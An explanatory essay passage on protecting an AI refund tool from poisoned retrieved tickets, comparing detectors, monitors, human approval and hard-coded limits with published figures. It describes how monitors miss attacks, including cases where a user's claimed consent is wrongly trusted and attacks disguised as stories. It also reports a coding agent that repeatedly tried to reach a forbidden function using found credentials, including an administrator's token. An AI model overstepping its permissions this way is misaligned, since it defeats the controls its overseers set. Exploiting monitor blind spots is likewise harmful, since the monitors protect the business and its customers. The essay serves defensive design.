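Test claims work only if staff guess correctly what the attacker wants. They also fail against a hidden trigger, because staff are unlikely to include the attacker's chosen sentence in a test. Even when a test claim retrieves a poisoned ticket, staff won't detect the poisoning if the ticket happens not to affect the model's output that time. The shop must also keep its test claims out of the example store, or they will become precedents for later claims.

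### Changes in refund rates

Suppose the tool handles 10,000 claims a week and approves 40% of them. The weekly total of 4,000 refunds would typically vary by about 49 through chance alone, so an attack that added 20 refunds would not stand out in that total.

The same 20 refunds are easier to detect in a narrower count. If the tool normally approves 10 of 200 late claims on unwanted goods, the typical variation is about 3, so a jump to 30 is almost certainly not chance. But the shop will notice the jump only if it already counts that category. If it counts hundreds of categories, some will jump every week by chance, and others will jump for legitimate reasons, such as a batch of leaking kettles or a courier strike.

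### Reading the model's internal activity

While a model processes text, each of its layers produces a set of numbers called activations. *RevPRAG* presents a detector that uses them to tell poisoned answers from correct ones. It records the activations at the last token of the prompt, across all layers, and puts them on a common scale. A small neural network then converts them into a point in space. Training uses three answers at a time and reduces the quantity

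L = max(d(a, p) − d(a, n) + margin, 0)

where a and p are answers of the same kind (both poisoned or both correct), n is an answer of the other kind, and d is the distance between two points. This pulls answers of the same kind together and pushes the two kinds apart. To classify a new answer, the detector finds the closest of 100 labelled examples and copies its label.

Across three sets of factual questions and five models, the detector caught 97.0% to 99.9% of poisoned answers and wrongly flagged 0.1% to 7.0% of correct ones. It did nearly as well when only one of the five retrieved texts was poisoned. The check takes about two milliseconds. Because it uses the prompt's last token, it could in principle stop an answer before the model writes it.

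These high rates come from a fairly easy test. It compared answers that an attack had changed with correct answers, so it doesn't show how often the detector would flag a wrong answer that no attack had caused. The largest model had 13 billion weights, and the test didn't include an attacker who knew about the detector. The models may also have learned the answers in training, so the detector might partly be picking up a conflict between the text and what the model already knew. If so, it would have a much weaker signal with the refund tool, and a genuine island ticket might look like a poisoned one.

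*When Context Bites* (2026) instead measures how much attention the model gives each retrieved document, adjusted for length. It reports that attention converges on the poisoned documents, whereas in a clean answer it spreads across the relevant ones. An island customer's claim could also concentrate attention on one document, without any poisoning, if only one of the four tickets came from an island.

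Most shops rent their models and can't read either signal, but the company that runs the model could. Google uses such detectors, called probes, on Gemini, although they are built to detect users seeking help with cyberattacks, not poisoned examples. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that a probe could fail badly when the kind of traffic changed. Two designs trained only on short prompts missed 88% and 99% of attacks placed in very long ones. The design they selected missed only 3% of these and wrongly flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts. But it flagged 11.5% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security and missed 42.5% of attacks that a model had disguised as stories. Moving a detector trained on trivia questions to a refund tool would also be a large change of traffic.

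### Rare attacks and false alarms

Suppose an attack affects 100 of a million answers, and a detector catches 95% of affected answers with a false-alarm rate of 1%. It raises

0.95 × 100 = 95 true alarms

0.01 × 999,900 = 9,999 false alarms

so fewer than one in 100 of its 10,094 alarms is true. At a minute each, staff would need 168 hours to find 95 bad answers. For half the alarms to be true, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.01%. Advani's classifier managed that proportion only because false claims were about 7% of the sessions it had to sort.

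The false-alarm rate can also depend on the documents. The rate for TRACE, Chen and colleagues' detector, tripled to 39% on 17 questions where at least three honest passages supported the same answer. Honest refund precedents would often support the same answer too.

A second, more careful check can remove many false alarms, though it may also discard true ones. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system that checks an agent's riskier actions before they run. A quick first stage wrongly flagged 8.5% of 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff. It missed 6.6% of a separate set of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. When the same model re-examined the flagged actions, reasoning before it decided, false alarms fell to 0.4% but misses rose to 17%. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. At the measured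 rates of 0.4% and 17%, a million actions that included 100 bad ones would produce about 4,000 false alarms and 83 true ones.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. A refund monitor could easily make the same mistake if a customer writes that someone on the phone had already agreed.

Other tests of auto mode gave very different results. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that it blocked 89% of dangerous commands in one study and that its miss rate on synthetic attacks fell from 12% to 7% after improvements. According to besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, researchers from HKUST and ETH Zurich found that it missed 81.0% of unauthorised actions and wrongly blocked 19.8% of legitimate ones. They used deliberately ambiguous tasks,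 and the account is second-hand, so 81% is a poor estimate of its miss rate in everyday use. But the spread suggests that a monitor's published miss rate is little guide to how it performs on other kinds of cases.

### What the monitor should read

A monitoring model that reads the four retrieved tickets can learn the same wrong rule as the refund tool. If three of the four are forged, it may well approve the refund for the same reason the tool did. It would be safer to show the monitor the order record, the proposed refund and the rules that staff have confirmed, and to leave out the tickets and the tool's explanation.

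Auto mode's classifier, for example, receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the text the agent has read or the reasons it gives. Hostile text in a file therefore can't mislead the classifier directly, but the classifier sometimes can't distinguish details the agent looked up from ones it made up. The design also relies on the user's messages to establish what the user wants, whereas in the refund tool the user may be the attacker. The shop's monitor should therefore treat the customer's message as a claim to check against the order record.

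### Holding, reversing and limiting actions

An alarm raised after money has been lost can only help prevent the next loss. People can also take a long time to notice a problem. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) reports that past incidents in one working agent system went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days. The paper's daily automatic check would find a problem within 24 hours, if at all, but it raised no alarms in 12 days of live use, so we can't tell from that record how accurate its alarms would be.

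The shop could hold refunds until staff approve them. Checking every claim would take far too long, but at a minute each, the 200 late claims on unwanted goods would take less than three and a half hours a week. Honest customers would wait longer, and staff might stop paying attention. Anthropic says users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code. In its study, 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% blocked it. The share who blocked it fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

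Anthropic has an interest in showing that its classifier beats human review, and the testers may have been less careful than usual because they were not working on their own projects. Still, the decline suggests that staff should see few requests, each shown with the order record. Approval also slows the work, and Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes human review as the bottleneck when agents work for hours or in parallel. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

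A late alarm can still help if the action is reversible. Claude Code lets its agent edit files inside a project without consulting the classifier, partly because the user can review the changes through version control. The shop could delay each refund payment by two days and run its checks every night. That would catch some errors before the money left, but every honest customer would have to wait too. The shop should also keep these refunds out of the example store until the delay ends. Otherwise the tool could keep copying a wrong decision even after the shop had cancelled the payment.

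Narrow permissions limit the damage when every check fails. Code outside the model could restrict refunds to the original payment card, cap them at the purchase price, and allow each customer only one automatic late refund per year. An attacker who would otherwise have received ten £40 refunds from one account would then get £40 instead of £400.

The limit has to be in code because a written instruction may not hold. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) tested coding agents with a gate that blocked certain requests whatever the agent did. The gate blocked requests in 5 of 90 steps. In one case, an agent tried seven times to reach a forbidden function, using every credential it could find, including an administrator's token from a backup file. With no gate and only a neutral instruction file, agents crossed a boundary in 4 of 60 runs. The paper's planned statistical tests were inconclusive,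 so these counts show what a gate can stop but not how much safer it makes a system.

Strict limits also block legitimate decisions. If the code forbids all automatic refunds on unwanted goods after 30 days, forged tickets can no longer trigger one, but island customers have to wait for staff to approve their refunds.
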